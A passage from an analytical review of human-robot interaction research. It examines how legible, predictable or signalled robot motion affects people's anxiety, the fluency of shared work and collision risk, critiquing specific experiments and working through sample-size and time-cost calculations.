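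Both experiments varied how regular the robot was, which is different from how legible its motion was. An arm that strictly alternates between the left and right cups is easy to anticipate, even if each reach doesn't reveal its goal until the end. If an arm instead picks cups at random but swings wide on each reach, its motion is irregular but legible, because people can't predict the next goal in advance but can recognize it soon after the arm starts moving. These results make it plausible that legible motion would calm people, but neither experiment tested that.

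Lichtenthäler and colleagues came closer in 2012, when they found that more legible motion raised perceived safety in a task where a robot crossed a person's path. That is the predicted direction, though perceived safety is related to anxiety but not the same thing. Path-crossing also makes it hard to change legibility alone, because a robot that shows early that it will pass behind someone often also leaves that person more room.

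Announcing a movement avoids this difficulty. A German research group, whose own experiment comes next, cites a 2003 study by Ikeura and colleagues in which people reacted more positively to a robot arm when a signal told them it was about to move. *SRL Proxemics*, a more recent study of wearable robot arms, offers a less clear-cut comparison. People's skin conductance rose more when the system decided how an arm would approach their body than when they had specified the approach themselves (median 0.85 against 0.25 in standardised units, r = .74, a large effect). The difference was not significant when the arm handed over objects, steadied things or withdrew. People who specified the approach knew what was coming, but they could also choose a gentler route and were in control, and any of these could explain their calmer response.

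### Experiments in which speed mattered more

In *Effects of movement speed and predictability in human–robot collaboration*, Koppenborg, Nickel and colleagues (2017) had participants work with an industrial robot in virtual reality and varied the speed and predictability of its movements. Participants performed worse when the robot's path was hard to predict, but higher ratings of anxiety and task load went with faster movement. This seems to contradict the claim that an unreadable robot makes people anxious.

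Four years earlier, the group had published numbers for what appears to be the same experiment. In Koppenborg, Lungfiel and colleagues (2013), *Auswirkung von Autonomie und Geschwindigkeit in der virtuellen Mensch-Roboter-Kollaboration*, 28 people did a second task while inspecting parts that the robot held out to them. The robot moved at 75 or 140 centimetres per second. It repeated the same pattern for some participants and often changed direction for others. Those with the repetitive robot took 4.3 seconds to judge a part and those with the erratic one took 4.9, a difference just short of significance (p = .055). Perceived effort was significantly higher at the faster speed (44.7) than at the slower one (40.7). The effects on anxiety were in the same direction as those on effort but fairly small.

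The experiment was much better at detecting effects of speed than effects of predictability. Each person worked at both speeds but with only one kind of path, so the researchers could compare people with themselves for speed but had to compare separate groups for predictability. Each group presumably had 14 people, who would have differed in how anxious they were anyway. Effort rose with speed by only about 0.3 standard deviations. If unpredictable paths had raised anxiety by the same amount, the experiment would have had about a one in eight chance of detecting it. The effect would have had to be more than a full standard deviation to give an 80 percent chance. So although the experiment is real evidence that speed matters, finding no effect of predictability on anxiety is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

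Hald's experiments raise a similar problem. He had people repeat a simple task with a robot arm and changed the robot's behaviour without warning halfway through. In one experiment, 40 people held down a sheet of paper while the robot drew a square between their hands. When the robot doubled its speed, reported trust dropped and then slowly recovered. When it halved its speed, the drop was not significant (p = .09). The two changes were equally unexpected, so Hald concluded that feeling safe mattered more than being able to predict the robot. Skin conductance didn't differ significantly between the conditions.

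His trust score in that experiment was the average of three ratings. One was how surprising people found the robot's reaching motion, with more surprise counting as less trust. A sudden change of speed could therefore lower the score by surprising people, even if it didn't make them uneasy.

To test changes of path, Hald had people and the robot move coloured cones across a table. Partway through, the robot either carried a cone along an arc that came closer to the person or put a cone in the right place and then moved it back. Trust fell significantly after the robot moved the cone back, but not after the arc. However, there were only 20 participants, in four groups of five. Among those who took turns with the robot, trust fell by 12 points out of 100 after the arc (p = .24) and by 14 points after the robot moved the cone back (p = .024). With groups this small, drops of nearly the same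 size can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold, so these data don't show that changes of path had no effect. Hald also suggests that some people were too busy with their own cones to notice the arc.

The evidence on speed is more solid, but the effects are modest. In Haney and colleagues' experiment, tripling the arm's speed from 60 to 180 degrees per second raised average fear by half a point on the six-point scale. Trust fell by little more than one point out of 100, and people did the task just as fast. *Einfluss von Geschwindigkeit und Nähe eines Roboters auf Leistung und Beanspruchung* (Naber, Lungfiel and colleagues, 2012) reports on the first six participants in a virtual-reality study. All six felt that the robot got in the way of their work even at the slowest working speed, 25 centimetres per second. Their anxiety scores were 44.7, 47.8 and 46.3 at low, medium and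 high speed. Six people are too few to settle anything, and they said they had hardly noticed the changes of speed, probably because a difficult reasoning task took up their attention. Another review, *Exploring psychophysiological methods for human-robot collaboration in construction* (2025), lists one study in which faster robots raised trust and another in which they raised arousal.

Speed and uncertainty are also harder to separate than the two-factor experiments suggest. A faster arm leaves less time to work out where it is going. Héraïz-Bekkis and colleagues argue that this is why people dislike fast robots even when the movements are otherwise identical. Haney's data fit this idea, since the arm's speed significantly affected how predictable people rated it. If they are right, part of the anxiety that researchers attribute to speed comes from not knowing what the robot will do next,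 and a clear signal before the movement should help most when the robot is fast.

### Keeping speed and closeness fixed

An experimenter can separate these causes by keeping the robot's motion the same and changing what people know about it. Using the arm and the two cups again, the experimenter programs the arm to make forty reaches, twenty to each cup, in the same order for everyone. A lamp on the arm's base lights up blue or yellow six seconds before each reach. In one half of the session, blue always means the left cup and yellow the right. In the other half, the colours are unrelated to which cup the arm reaches for.

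The lamp comes on six seconds before the reach because a skin-conductance response takes between one and five seconds to appear. If the lamp came on just before the reach, the experimenter couldn't tell tension about the coming movement from a reaction to the movement itself. Six seconds is a much longer warning than most working robots could give, so any result would have to be checked with shorter ones. To check that people have learned the colours, the experimenter should stop now and then and ask which cup comes next.

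How close a person is to the robot's arm depends on the person as well as the robot. Uneasy people may lean away from the arm, which may calm them. The experimenter would then see little difference in skin conductance and might conclude that the information had no effect. To prevent this, the experimenter should fix the chair in place and use a camera to record the distance between the arm and the nearest part of the body, so that leaning back counts as a result too.

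An experiment needs fewer participants if everyone takes part in both halves. About 90 people are then enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting an average change of 0.3 standard deviations, where the standard deviation is that of the individual changes. Comparing two separate groups would take about 175 people in each. The experiments in the review by Hopko and colleagues had 21 participants on average, leaving out four surveys and other unusually large samples.

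But if each person does both halves, the first may affect how they respond in the second. Matsubara and colleagues suspect that responses to the robot's regular movements in the Toyohashi experiment stayed high because people had also experienced the irregular ones. Similarly, someone who has just spent twenty reaches with a meaningless lamp may not trust it when it becomes accurate. The experimenter should tell people at the start of each half whether the colours mean anything, and have half the participants begin with the meaningless lamp. If the order matters, only the first half of each person's session is safe to use, and the experiment will again need the larger groups.

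The same method works without a lamp. To test regularity, the arm can take the cups in strict alternation for one group and in random order for another, making the same forty reaches for both. Legible motion is harder to test because a wide swing necessarily changes the path. One option is to do what Héraïz-Bekkis and colleagues did and bias the other possible causes against the hypothesis. If the legible reach comes slightly closer to the person and moves slightly faster than the direct one, and people are still calmer with it, neither closeness nor speed can be the reason.

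Knowing how large each effect is may be just as useful for a particular workplace. Naber and colleagues planned to combine three speeds with three distances, from 30 to 140 centimetres. Testing each combination with an informative lamp and with an uninformative one would show whether information still matters when the robot is slow and far away. If it doesn't, slowing the robot down might be a cheaper solution than redesigning its movements.

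### What people get used to

Much of the evidence supports the objection that people get used to robots. In Haney's experiment, fear and surprise fell significantly over 27 trials, and trust rose. In Hald's drawing task, people regained trust after the robot sped up, even though it stayed fast. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration and Future Perspectives* (2025) reports that people are more stressed when they first approach and program a robot than they are later. The reaction to closeness fades even when no robot is involved, as participants in the avatar experiment reported less discomfort from one block of trials to the next.

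This kind of habituation removes people's response to novelty and to anything they can learn to expect. After twenty meetings with a robot that always drives straight, people have nothing left to learn about it. Matsubara and colleagues' results with a stop-and-go robot suggest that the response persists when people learn nothing from repeated encounters. They link this to a broader finding in psychology that uncertain stimuli cause anxiety and aversion.

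Part of this conclusion rests on comparing two separate experiments, one in which responses faded and one in which they didn't. These experiments differed in more than predictability, since only the second included a robot that stood still. The lack of fading in the stylus task doesn't strengthen the conclusion. People's hands kept veering by about the same amount from the eleventh trial to the hundredth, but they did so with the regular stick as well as the irregular ones. People were probably just steering around an obstacle, which they had the same reason to do on every trial.

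None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens over months. Pauses that look random on the first day may follow a rule. If a delivery robot stopped whenever someone opened a door near it, for example, hospital staff who pass it every day would work that out, but visitors would not. Habituation can't help a bystander who meets the robot once, and it helps a co-worker only if the robot's behaviour has a pattern that a person can discover. Someone choosing a robot can check for such a pattern by asking people who have worked with it for a few weeks to predict when it will stop, and comparing their answers with those of newcomers.

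There is little evidence from workplaces. Hopko and colleagues describe a survey in which manufacturing workers' main fear about collaborative robots was that the robot would hit them. Not knowing where an arm is going could well add to that fear, but the survey didn't compare readable robots with unreadable ones. The laboratory participants also don't represent factory workers well. Their average age was about 27, compared with nearly 45 for American machinery manufacturing workers, and only 13 of the 61 papers explicitly stated how much experience participants had with such robots.

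The participants in virtual reality also knew that the robot couldn't hurt them. Haney and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the ratings, although they cite earlier work in which people felt about as safe with virtual robots as with physical ones. If people mainly fear being hit, virtual experiments may understate how much uncertainty bothers them.

A company that already has such a robot could run the lamp comparison on its own floor. The robot would keep its usual program. In some weeks the lamp would show the robot's next goal, and in others it would show only that the power is on. Workers would rate their unease at the end of each shift, and a camera would record how far they stayed from the robot. If unease or distance still differs between the two kinds of week after two or three months, the lamp's novelty is unlikely to be the reason.

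## Measuring the time and effort lost in shared work

A worker who is calm next to a robot can still lose time waiting to see which part it is going for, or picking up the wrong part and having to put it back. Researchers use measures of fluency to look for these losses. Hoffman (2019), in *Evaluating Fluency*, treats fluency as a different goal from efficiency, because a team can finish on time and still work together badly.

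### What the total time can hide

The simplest measure is task time, which runs from the start of a joint job to its end. Idle time is the time one partner spends waiting, and researchers record it separately for the person and the robot. Concurrent activity is the share of task time during which both are working. Functional delay is the time between one partner finishing an action and the other starting the next, and it is negative if the second partner starts before the first has finished. Researchers also count the errors that somebody has to undo and measure how long undoing them takes.

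Task time matters most to whoever pays for the robot, but it can stay the same while the person's work gets harder. Suppose an arm needs ten seconds to fetch a cup and a person needs six seconds to fetch the matching lid. If the person recognises the cup after one second, the lid is ready at seven seconds and the person waits three more for the arm. If the person needs four seconds to recognise the cup, the lid is ready at ten seconds, just as the arm arrives. In both cases the task time is ten seconds, the person's idle time is four seconds and concurrent activity lasts six seconds, so only the person's start time shows the difference.

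The late start still matters. The person who recognised the cup early has three seconds to spare, enough to recover from dropping the lid. The other person spent four seconds watching the arm and has none. If the company then speeds up the arm so that it finishes in eight seconds, and recognition takes as long as before, the first pair finishes in eight seconds and the second in ten.

Asking people how fluent the work seemed can miss some of the lost time. Hoffman showed online viewers simulations of a person and a robot taking turns to handle objects in a shared workspace. The viewers' ratings of fluency were related to how long the person was idle and to the functional delay, but not significantly to the robot's idle time or to concurrent activity. A robot that stands idle for half the shift could therefore still get a good rating for fluency, even though the lost time costs its owner money.

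### Preparing tea with a robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) measured how soon people could start their own part of a shared job. Eighteen people prepared tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup and the person gathered ingredients from bins of the same colour, so the person had to work out which cup the robot was reaching for. The study's measure, coordination time, ran from the robot's first movement until the person named the right colour or reached for the right ingredients.

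Each round had four orders. The robot took the two front cups first and then the two at the back, so people had to guess on the first and third orders but could work out the second and fourth by elimination. The cups were far apart on the first order, and closer together and further from the robot on the third. The researchers used the ambiguous third order for their main comparison. Everyone did one round with each type of motion (functional, predictable and legible), in a sequence that varied from person to person. All the robot's reaches took the same time.

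Coordination time on the ambiguous order was 33 percent shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = .01), and 17 of the 18 people were faster. The legible reach showed the robot's goal sooner by swinging away from the wrong cup. People took by far the longest to read functional motion. One participant called out "Wait for me!" while hurrying to catch up with the robot.

Predictable motion did as well as legible motion on the first order, where the cups were far enough apart for a direct reach to reveal the goal. The advantage of legible motion therefore depends on the layout of the table, and a company might get the same benefit by moving the cups farther apart. It also depends on what people already know. One participant noticed that the robot took the cups in the same order every round, and by the last round had hardly any coordination time even with functional motion.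 Workers on a repetitive production line would learn the order in the same way.

Functional motion probably did worse in this experiment than it usually would. The planner that produces it gives a different path each time, and the researchers generated several and chose the least legible one to see what happens when such a planner accidentally produces a misleading reach.

Total time, measured until the person put the last ingredient on the tray, was also significantly longer with functional motion than with predictable motion. The difference between predictable and legible motion was not significant (p = .27). Videos showed that some people who recognised the cup early looked back at the robot to check, which used up part of the time they had saved.

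Legible motion probably still saved a little time. Fifteen of the 18 people finished sooner with it, and if the motion had made no difference, a split this uneven would happen in fewer than one in a hundred experiments. The statistical test that Dragan and colleagues report seems to have failed to detect the saving because it treated the three rounds as if different people had done them. The reported degrees of freedom (2 and 51) match a test of three separate groups of 18. Such a test cannot separate a small, consistent improvement from the ordinary differences between quick and slow people.

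But the saving may not have made the tea ready any sooner. The robot generally took longer over its part than the person did, and an order isn't complete until the cup is on the tray. As with the lids, someone who gathered the ingredients faster mostly spent the saved time waiting for the robot.

People rated functional motion lowest on every scale, including fluency, trust and comfort. They tended to rate legible motion higher than predictable motion, but not significantly, and they felt equally safe with both. But when they had to choose which version was fastest, which was easiest and which they preferred, they favoured the legible one significantly more than the predictable one, and 12 of the 18 preferred it overall.

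They also tended to rate the legible reach as more predictable than the direct one, though the researchers had designed it to depart from the expected path. Some described the direct reach as inefficient. When 16 people online had no tea to prepare and only had to say which motion matched their expectation, they chose the direct reach about 70 percent of the time. People who have just worked with a robot seem to call its motion predictable if it made their own job easy. A questionnaire about predictability after a shared task therefore can't replace a prediction test.

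### Errors that go unnoticed

A person who misunderstands a robot may also carry on for a while before noticing. Breazeal and colleagues recorded how much time people lost this way in their 2005 experiment with Leonardo, a humanoid robot that could gesture but not speak. People taught Leonardo the names of three coloured buttons and then asked it to switch them all on. The robot ran on its own, so it sometimes misheard a phrase or missed a pointing gesture.

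For nine participants, Leonardo looked at whatever they pointed to and shrugged with a puzzled face when it hadn't understood. For another nine, it looked straight ahead and only nodded or shook its head in answer to direct questions. The first group averaged 101 seconds and three errors, and the second averaged 175 seconds and six errors.

The more errors there were, the more the cues helped. Sessions with at most one error averaged 64 seconds with the cues and 82 without. Sessions with more than four errors averaged 118 seconds with the cues and 401 without. Someone who pointed at the blue button and saw Leonardo still looking at the red one could correct the mistake immediately, often by naming the red button instead. Without the cues, people discovered the mistake only when they asked for the blue button and Leonardo failed to press it. By then they also had to work out which earlier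 step had gone wrong.

These differences are large, but Breazeal and colleagues give no significance test for them, and each group had only nine people. The speech recognition worked better for some speakers than for others, so a few people whose speech it recognized poorly could have raised the second group's average considerably. Comparing sessions with similar numbers of errors reduces this problem but leaves only a few people in each comparison.

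In both groups, Leonardo looked at a button before pressing it, so everyone could see its next action equally well. The second group lacked evidence of what Leonardo had understood, so the experiment is not quite about intention. A robot arm that has misheard an instruction might reach legibly for the wrong cup, and the person would discover the error only once the reach began.

A false cue can also waste time. In one session, the robot Leonardo nodded by accident after a person had named a button. The person took the nod to mean that Leonardo had learned the name, and needed longer than usual to discover that it hadn't.

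The two groups did not differ in how effective they thought the interaction was, although one took 74 seconds longer. Each person had met only one version of Leonardo and had nothing to compare it with. Workers who have used only one robot also lack a comparison, so asking them whether it wastes their time may not reveal much.

How much a robot's nonverbal behaviour helps also depends on how difficult the task is. In *Robot nonverbal behavior improves task performance in difficult collaborations*, Admoni, Weng and colleagues (2016) made a shared task harder by giving people more steps to memorise or by interrupting them. The robot's nonverbal behaviour helped people remember more and finish sooner when the task was hard, but had little effect on how much they remembered or how they completed the task when it was easy. A trial that uses a simple task without interruptions could therefore miss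 a benefit that would appear in harder work.

### Taking an object from a robot

In a handover, the receiver often knows what the robot is going to do, but not where the object will end up or which way round it will be. The receiver can't prepare the right grip until that becomes visible.

Keenan and Dessing (2025) studied handovers from a robot arm in virtual reality in *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers*. People used a real metal rod, whose virtual tip acted as a magnet, to take a small peg from the arm and put it into a holder. In the experiment on orientation, 24 people received the peg in different orientations, and the researchers varied how early in the robot's movement the final orientation became visible. People performed better when they could see it earlier. An arm that turns the object only at the last moment makes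 the receiver wait or correct the grip late, even if the receiver knew from the start that a handover was coming.

Keenan and Dessing also compared arms that sped up and slowed down in different ways. Glasauer and colleagues (2010) had found that people reacted faster in a handover when the robot moved with a smooth, human-like speed profile than with a conventional industrial one, possibly because human-like movement is easier to read. Keenan and Dessing found a benefit from smooth movement too, but it seemed to come mainly from the last phase, when the arm slowed down before the person took the peg. A peg that is barely moving is easier to pick up, whether or not the person could predict where it would stop. A faster handover therefore does not by itself show that the receiver understood the robot's intention sooner.

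### Who goes first when paths cross

When a person and a wheeled robot approach the same point from different directions, the person has to decide whether to walk in front of the robot or behind it. Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018), in *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, tested how a robot could make that decision easier. Twelve people walked between two tables while a small robot crossed their path. The robot was set to let the person go first on some trials and to go first itself on others. The people also had arithmetic questions to remember, so they could not give the robot their full attention.

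Each person met three versions of the robot. The first only avoided collisions. The second predicted how the person would respond to its movements, so it slowed down early when it meant to yield. The third did the same and could also signal the person through a wearable vibrating device. Three short pulses meant the person should go first, and one long vibration meant the robot would.

With the third version, people went first in 92 percent of the trials in which the robot meant to yield and in 9 percent of those in which it did not. (The table in the same paper lists 94 and 11 percent.) With motion alone, the figures were 72 and 50 percent. The robot that only avoided collisions did worst, at 33 and 55 percent, so people were more likely to go first when they were supposed to wait. It braked so late when yielding that it looked as if it would keep going.

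The vibration helped most when the robot was not going to yield, and in those trials the difference from motion alone was significant (p = .027). When the robot did yield, both of the more communicative versions did significantly better than the basic one, with no significant difference reported between the two. Slowing down early may be enough to show that the robot will yield, but continuing to drive is a poor signal that it will go first.

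Motion alone also worked differently for different people. Bold walkers soon discovered that the robot would slow down for them. Timid walkers hung back, so the robot sometimes detected nobody close enough to yield to and didn't slow down, even when it was set to let them pass. They then missed the cue that they could go.

Che and colleagues measured how far people walked, a common measure of effort in navigation, but did not report how much time people saved. With motion and vibration together, the average path was 6.42 metres when the robot yielded and 6.64 when it didn't, compared with 6.79 and 6.91 for the basic version. Walking the 37 or 27 centimetres saved would take 0.2 to 0.3 seconds at an ordinary speed. That probably understates the benefit, because stopping for two seconds to see what the robot will do adds no distance. Adding the vibration to the early braking did not shorten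 paths significantly.

Trust changed much more than distance. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated their trust in the basic robot at 3.33, in the one that communicated by motion at 4.58, and in the one that also used vibration at 6.58. All the differences were significant, but the ratings come from one general question about each version, which people answered after trying all three. They had also practised with the vibrations and passed a recognition test before they started, whereas a visitor in a corridor would have neither the device nor the training.

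### When the signal itself takes time

In *Feedback modalities in human-cobot collaboration*, Biton, Cohen and Shoval (2026) report an experiment in which signals slowed people down in one task and appeared to speed them up in another. Seventy-nine engineering students did two tasks with a robot arm. In the first, the student and the arm took turns adding wooden blocks to a tower. In the second, they moved a ball along a path together. The student pulled it sideways with a string while the arm controlled its forward movement. The students did both tasks without signals, with speech, with messages on a screen, and with both speech and messages. The ball task also had a version in which a red circle on the tabletop screen marked where the ball should go next.

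| Signal | Block tower (minutes) | Moving the ball (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 2.05 |
| Speech | 2.62 | 1.85 |
| Screen | 2.87 | 1.70 |
| Speech and screen | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| Circle marking the next target | not tested | 1.23 |

Building the tower took 43 seconds longer with speech and screen combined than with no signal. The signals only told people that it was their turn, which they could already see when the arm placed its block. They may have waited for the message anyway, and a few seconds at each block would add up. A company that went by the questionnaire would still have chosen this version, the slowest, because more people reported feeling comfortable with the combined signals (65 percent against 53 percent) and more said they understood the task.

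In the ball task, the circle cut the time by 40 percent compared with no signal. Timely information helped more than in the tower task because the person and the arm had to act at the same moment, and after an error they had to bring the ball back to the path before going on. But the circle and the spoken instructions to pull left or right were guidance on what the person should do next, not information about the robot's own intention. The experiment therefore supports giving people guidance in difficult joint work, and only indirectly supports making the robot easier to understand.

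The order of the conditions is a more serious problem, because Biton and colleagues used the same order for everyone, with four repetitions of each condition. If they followed the order in which they list the conditions, people had moved the ball sixteen times before they saw the circle, and practice alone could have made them much faster. Practice can't explain the tower results, since it should have made the later conditions faster and they were slower. Fatigue or boredom might have contributed to the slowdown, even with two-minute rests between conditions. The finding that signals can make a simple task slower is therefore the more convincing of the two.

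### Legible decisions over a longer task

A robot can also show its intention through the order of its actions. If a robot and a person are assembling a cabinet with drawers, the robot can gather all the parts of the frame before it starts building. The person can then tell that the drawers are theirs to build. Fetching each part only when it is needed might take no longer, but the person would have less evidence of what the robot intends to build.

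*Using Legibility to Improve Interactions with Agents during Multi-User Interactions* (Faria, 2023) presents a method for choosing legible actions. At each step, the robot prefers the action that best distinguishes its goal from the other possible goals. In an online test, 150 people watched videos of a robot moving through a maze and stopped each video when they thought they knew its destination. They were right 85 percent of the time when the robot chose legible actions and 70 percent when it took the most efficient route. The average times were 15.67 and 18.22 seconds, respectively.

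Faria recorded the full length of the video as the time for every wrong answer, so the difference in time may not mean that anyone recognised the goal sooner. If the videos lasted 30 seconds on average and correct answers took 13 seconds in both groups, the extra wrong answers alone would produce the whole difference. The result is good evidence that people guessed more accurately, but much weaker evidence that they guessed faster. The participants also only watched videos.

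The evidence on joint work comes from simulations without people. In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) put two software agents on a grid with six food items. A leader knew the order in which to collect them, and a follower had to infer it from the leader's movements. Neither could pick up an item alone. With a legible leader, the pair needed significantly fewer steps on five of the seven grid sizes.

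The two exceptions show that earlier understanding can fail to shorten the whole task by much. On the eight-by-eight grid, the follower recognised each item between half a step and a full step sooner, or three to six steps sooner over the six items. But the pair finished only one step earlier on average, in 54 steps instead of 55. The leader's longer route may have used up some of the gain, and some of it probably could never have saved steps, because a follower that is still unsure may already be walking in the right direction.

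The same thing happened when the two agents had to catch seven prey that ran away. On the smallest grid, the legible pair needed about 90 steps and the other pair 113. On the middle grid, the legible pair's follower still recognised the next target sooner, but both pairs took about 135 steps. Faria and colleagues suggest that a leader that takes a roundabout route to make its target clear gives the prey time to gather. On the largest grid, legibility did not improve recognition or reduce the total number of steps.

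The simulated follower never hesitates or looks back to check, and it infers goals with a formula much like the one the legible leader uses to choose its actions. A person may apply a different rule. The simulations can show when early recognition would shorten a job if people reasoned like the follower, but not whether people do reason that way.

### Working out the cost for one robot

Delays that seem trivial individually can add up over a shift. If a worker encounters a robot arm 200 times in an eight-hour shift and hesitates for 1.5 seconds each time before deciding what to do, the worker loses five minutes, or about 1 percent of the shift.

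These numbers are invented, but a company can measure its own. It can film the worker in ordinary encounters with the robot and in encounters where someone has told the worker the robot's goal beforehand. If the worker starts 1.5 seconds later without being told, that delay comes from not knowing the goal. Timing every pause would also count moments when the worker was tired or looking for a tool.

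Legible motion is unlikely to remove all of the hesitation. If it removes a third, as it did with the coordination time for the tea orders, it saves half a second per encounter, or 100 seconds a shift, minus the extra time that the legible movement takes. The tea experiment gave every reach the same duration, so its legible reaches took no extra time.

Suppose a direct reach takes three seconds and the arm moves at the same speed on a longer path. The bent path calculated earlier from the legibility formula was 2.7 percent longer, which would add 0.08 seconds. The net saving would then be 0.42 seconds per encounter, or 84 seconds per shift. A path 20 percent longer would add 0.6 seconds, and the team would lose 20 seconds per shift overall. The team would break even if the longer path added half a second, or about 17 percent, to the reach.

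The calculation changes if the robot also makes legible movements when nobody is there to see them. In general,

net saving = (encounters × hesitation removed) − (legible movements × extra time per movement)

If the arm makes 1,000 legible movements a shift and a worker is present for only 200, the saving is still 100 seconds, but all 1,000 movements take extra time. The break-even point falls to a tenth of a second per movement, or about 3 percent of the reach. A robot that can detect people could avoid the unnecessary extra time by taking the direct path whenever it is alone. It could do the same when only one goal is plausible, since legible motion gave no benefit on the unambiguous tea order.

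The same formula works for an added signal. A lamp that lights up while the arm is already moving adds no time, but a spoken announcement that delays the arm by one second adds 200 seconds over 200 encounters. If the announcement too removes a third of the hesitation, it saves only half that time.

Subtracting the robot's seconds from the worker's makes sense only if both delay the finished product. If the worker always ends up waiting for the arm, as in the example with the lids, removing hesitation won't speed up production, and a slower reach will slow it down. A slightly slower reach doesn't delay production if the arm always waits for the worker, so the full half second is saved. Anyone using the formula therefore needs to know first which partner is waiting at the end of each cycle.

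The calculation should also include errors. If the worker picks up the wrong part in 2 percent of the 200 encounters and needs 20 seconds to correct each mistake, the four errors add 80 seconds a shift. A worker under pressure to start sooner may stop waiting until the robot's goal is clear. If that saves half a second per encounter but raises the error rate from 2 to 5 percent, the six additional errors take 120 seconds to correct, which is more than the 100 seconds saved.

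## Judging whether unreadable motion raises the risk of collision

A worker who reaches for a part before the robot's goal is clear may also put a hand where the arm is about to go. The effect on collisions is harder to measure than the effect on working time, because robots hardly ever hit anyone in an experiment. Researchers therefore measure things that happen before a collision, such as sudden sidesteps, and infer the risk from those.

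### From a misreading to a collision

Suppose a person and a delivery robot are approaching each other in a corridor. Several things have to go wrong before they collide. They have to be on paths that would meet if both carried on. The person has to misread the robot, for instance by expecting it to keep to one wall when its planned path follows the other. Both then have to pick the same side, or reach the same spot at the same moment. Finally, the person has to fail to jump aside and the robot has to fail to brake in time.

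An invented example shows why researchers rarely study the whole chain from unreadable motion to collision. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 meetings between a person and a robot begin with conflicting paths. If people misread the robot in 40 percent of those and then pick the same side as the robot half the time, there are 60 near misses. If neither recovers in one near miss out of 1,000, there are 6 collisions per 100,000 meetings. More legible motion that halved the misreadings would reduce this to 3. An experimenter would need about 780,000 meetings with each version of the robot for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, but only about 750 with each to detect the drop in near misses from 60 to 30 per 1,000.

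So researchers use indirect measures, each covering only part of the chain from misreading to collision. A prediction test shows whether people misread the robot. Counting how often the person and the robot choose the same side also covers the choice that follows, as does Che and colleagues' record of who went first when paths crossed. Abrupt changes in a person's speed are a sign that they recovered late. Asking people whether they expect the robot to bump into them gives their opinion of the risk, which may be wrong.

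Inferring collisions from near misses also assumes that legibility doesn't affect how often people avoid a collision after misreading a robot. Suppose people stop watching a robot because its signals have always been right. If legible motion halves the number of misreadings but doubles the chance that a person fails to jump aside after one, the number of collisions stays the same.

### Meeting a robot in a narrow hallway

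Goyal and colleagues tested people who had to walk past a moving robot in a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long, built from room dividers. Forty-five people from a university played factory inspectors, walking back and forth to put coloured stickers on an easel at each end. A wheeled robot drove the opposite way each time, so the person and robot met head-on at every crossing. Each person made six crossings with each of five versions of the robot's software, in an order that varied between people.

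One version produced functional motion, and another favoured movements that made its destination clear. A third chose a passing side at random and steered toward it early. The adaptive version predicted which side the person would take and signalled that it would take the other. The last, called Social Momentum, exaggerated its movement toward whichever passing side the robot and the person already seemed to be settling on.

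| What the robot signalled | Competence (1–9) | Discomfort (1–9) | Conflict settled before closest approach (seconds) | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (functional motion) | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 | 9% |
| Random passing side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 | 18% |
| Adaptive passing side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 | 19% |
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 | 23% |

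The researchers measured smoothness by people's average acceleration, which is higher when they speed up and slow down abruptly. People moved significantly more smoothly with all three passing-side versions than with functional motion. People moved least smoothly when the robot signalled its destination.

Signalling the destination also got the worst ratings for competence and discomfort, although neither was significantly worse than for functional motion. People in a hallway don't need a signal to know that a robot driving toward the far end is going there. Driving straight at the far end shows that destination most clearly, but it keeps the robot in the person's way. Participants complained that this version "ignored my location".

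People also agreed more with the statement "The robot will bump into me in the future" when the robot signalled its destination or a random side than when it used either of the two versions that adapted to them. Agreement was significantly higher for functional motion than for Social Momentum. A robot that clearly signals the side the person was about to take may be legible but still seem threatening.

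The check on whether people understood the robot is the weak point. Participants rated how quickly and accurately they could tell "where the robot wants to go", and the ratings did not differ significantly between the five versions. This may be because of the wording, since everyone knew where the robot was going, and someone who had no idea on which side it would pass could still give a high rating. But the ratings are also consistent with people moving more smoothly because the robot got out of their way, not because they understood it better.

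Goyal and colleagues tried to settle this afterwards by analysing the recorded paths. At each moment, they calculated how close the person and the robot would come if both kept their current speed and direction. They counted the conflict as resolved once this predicted gap rose to 0.8 metres and stayed there. At the participants' average walking speed, that happened when the two were about 2.3 metres apart with Social Momentum and 0.4 metres apart with functional motion. The researchers take earlier resolution to mean that people recognised sooner which side the robot would pass on.

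A robot that moves aside early widens the predicted gap by itself, though, even if the person is looking at the floor. The robot's share of the avoidance was also larger in the versions that settled conflicts early. The random-side version's smoother meetings can't be due to following the usual passing convention, because it often passed on the side people don't normally use. But it also moved over early, so the early movement itself could still explain the smoother meetings.

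In the second study, 45 other people did the same task while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. They encountered only three versions of the robot's motion: functional motion, the adaptive passing side and Social Momentum. They walked more slowly than the undistracted group, at 0.96 metres per second compared with 1.11. Social Momentum still made their movement significantly smoother than functional motion did. The adaptive version also made it smoother, but not significantly, and the researchers found no evidence that distraction had changed the effect of any version. However, participants no longer rated the versions differently.

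Goyal and colleagues suggest that distracted pedestrians respond to a robot's movement without consciously working out what it means. That may be right, but the settlement times point to a simpler explanation. The robot did more of the avoiding than in the first study, and the distracted walkers may have kept further to one side from the start. Settlement times were longer than in the first study for all three versions, at 0.81 seconds with functional motion, 1.78 with the adaptive version and 2.35 with Social Momentum. If settlement time measured understanding, these results would mean that people understood the robot sooner when they were answering questions on a phone. Slower walking explains only part of the increase, because with Social Momentum the person and the robot were about 3 metres apart when the conflict was settled.

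Settlement time is still useful for judging collision risk, because two paths that separate 2 metres before the meeting point are safer than two that separate at the last moment, no matter who moved. Someone choosing a robot for a hospital corridor has good reason to want one that moves over early and adapts to the person. The study provides much weaker evidence that people collide with robots because they can't tell what the robots intend to do.

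The robot also drove at only 0.33 metres per second, less than a third of walking pace, so people had plenty of time to recover from a wrong guess. In a further analysis, Social Momentum had the largest advantage among people who walked fast. Legible motion might matter more with a faster robot, which would also leave people less time to react, but none of these studies tested one.

### When a look points the wrong way

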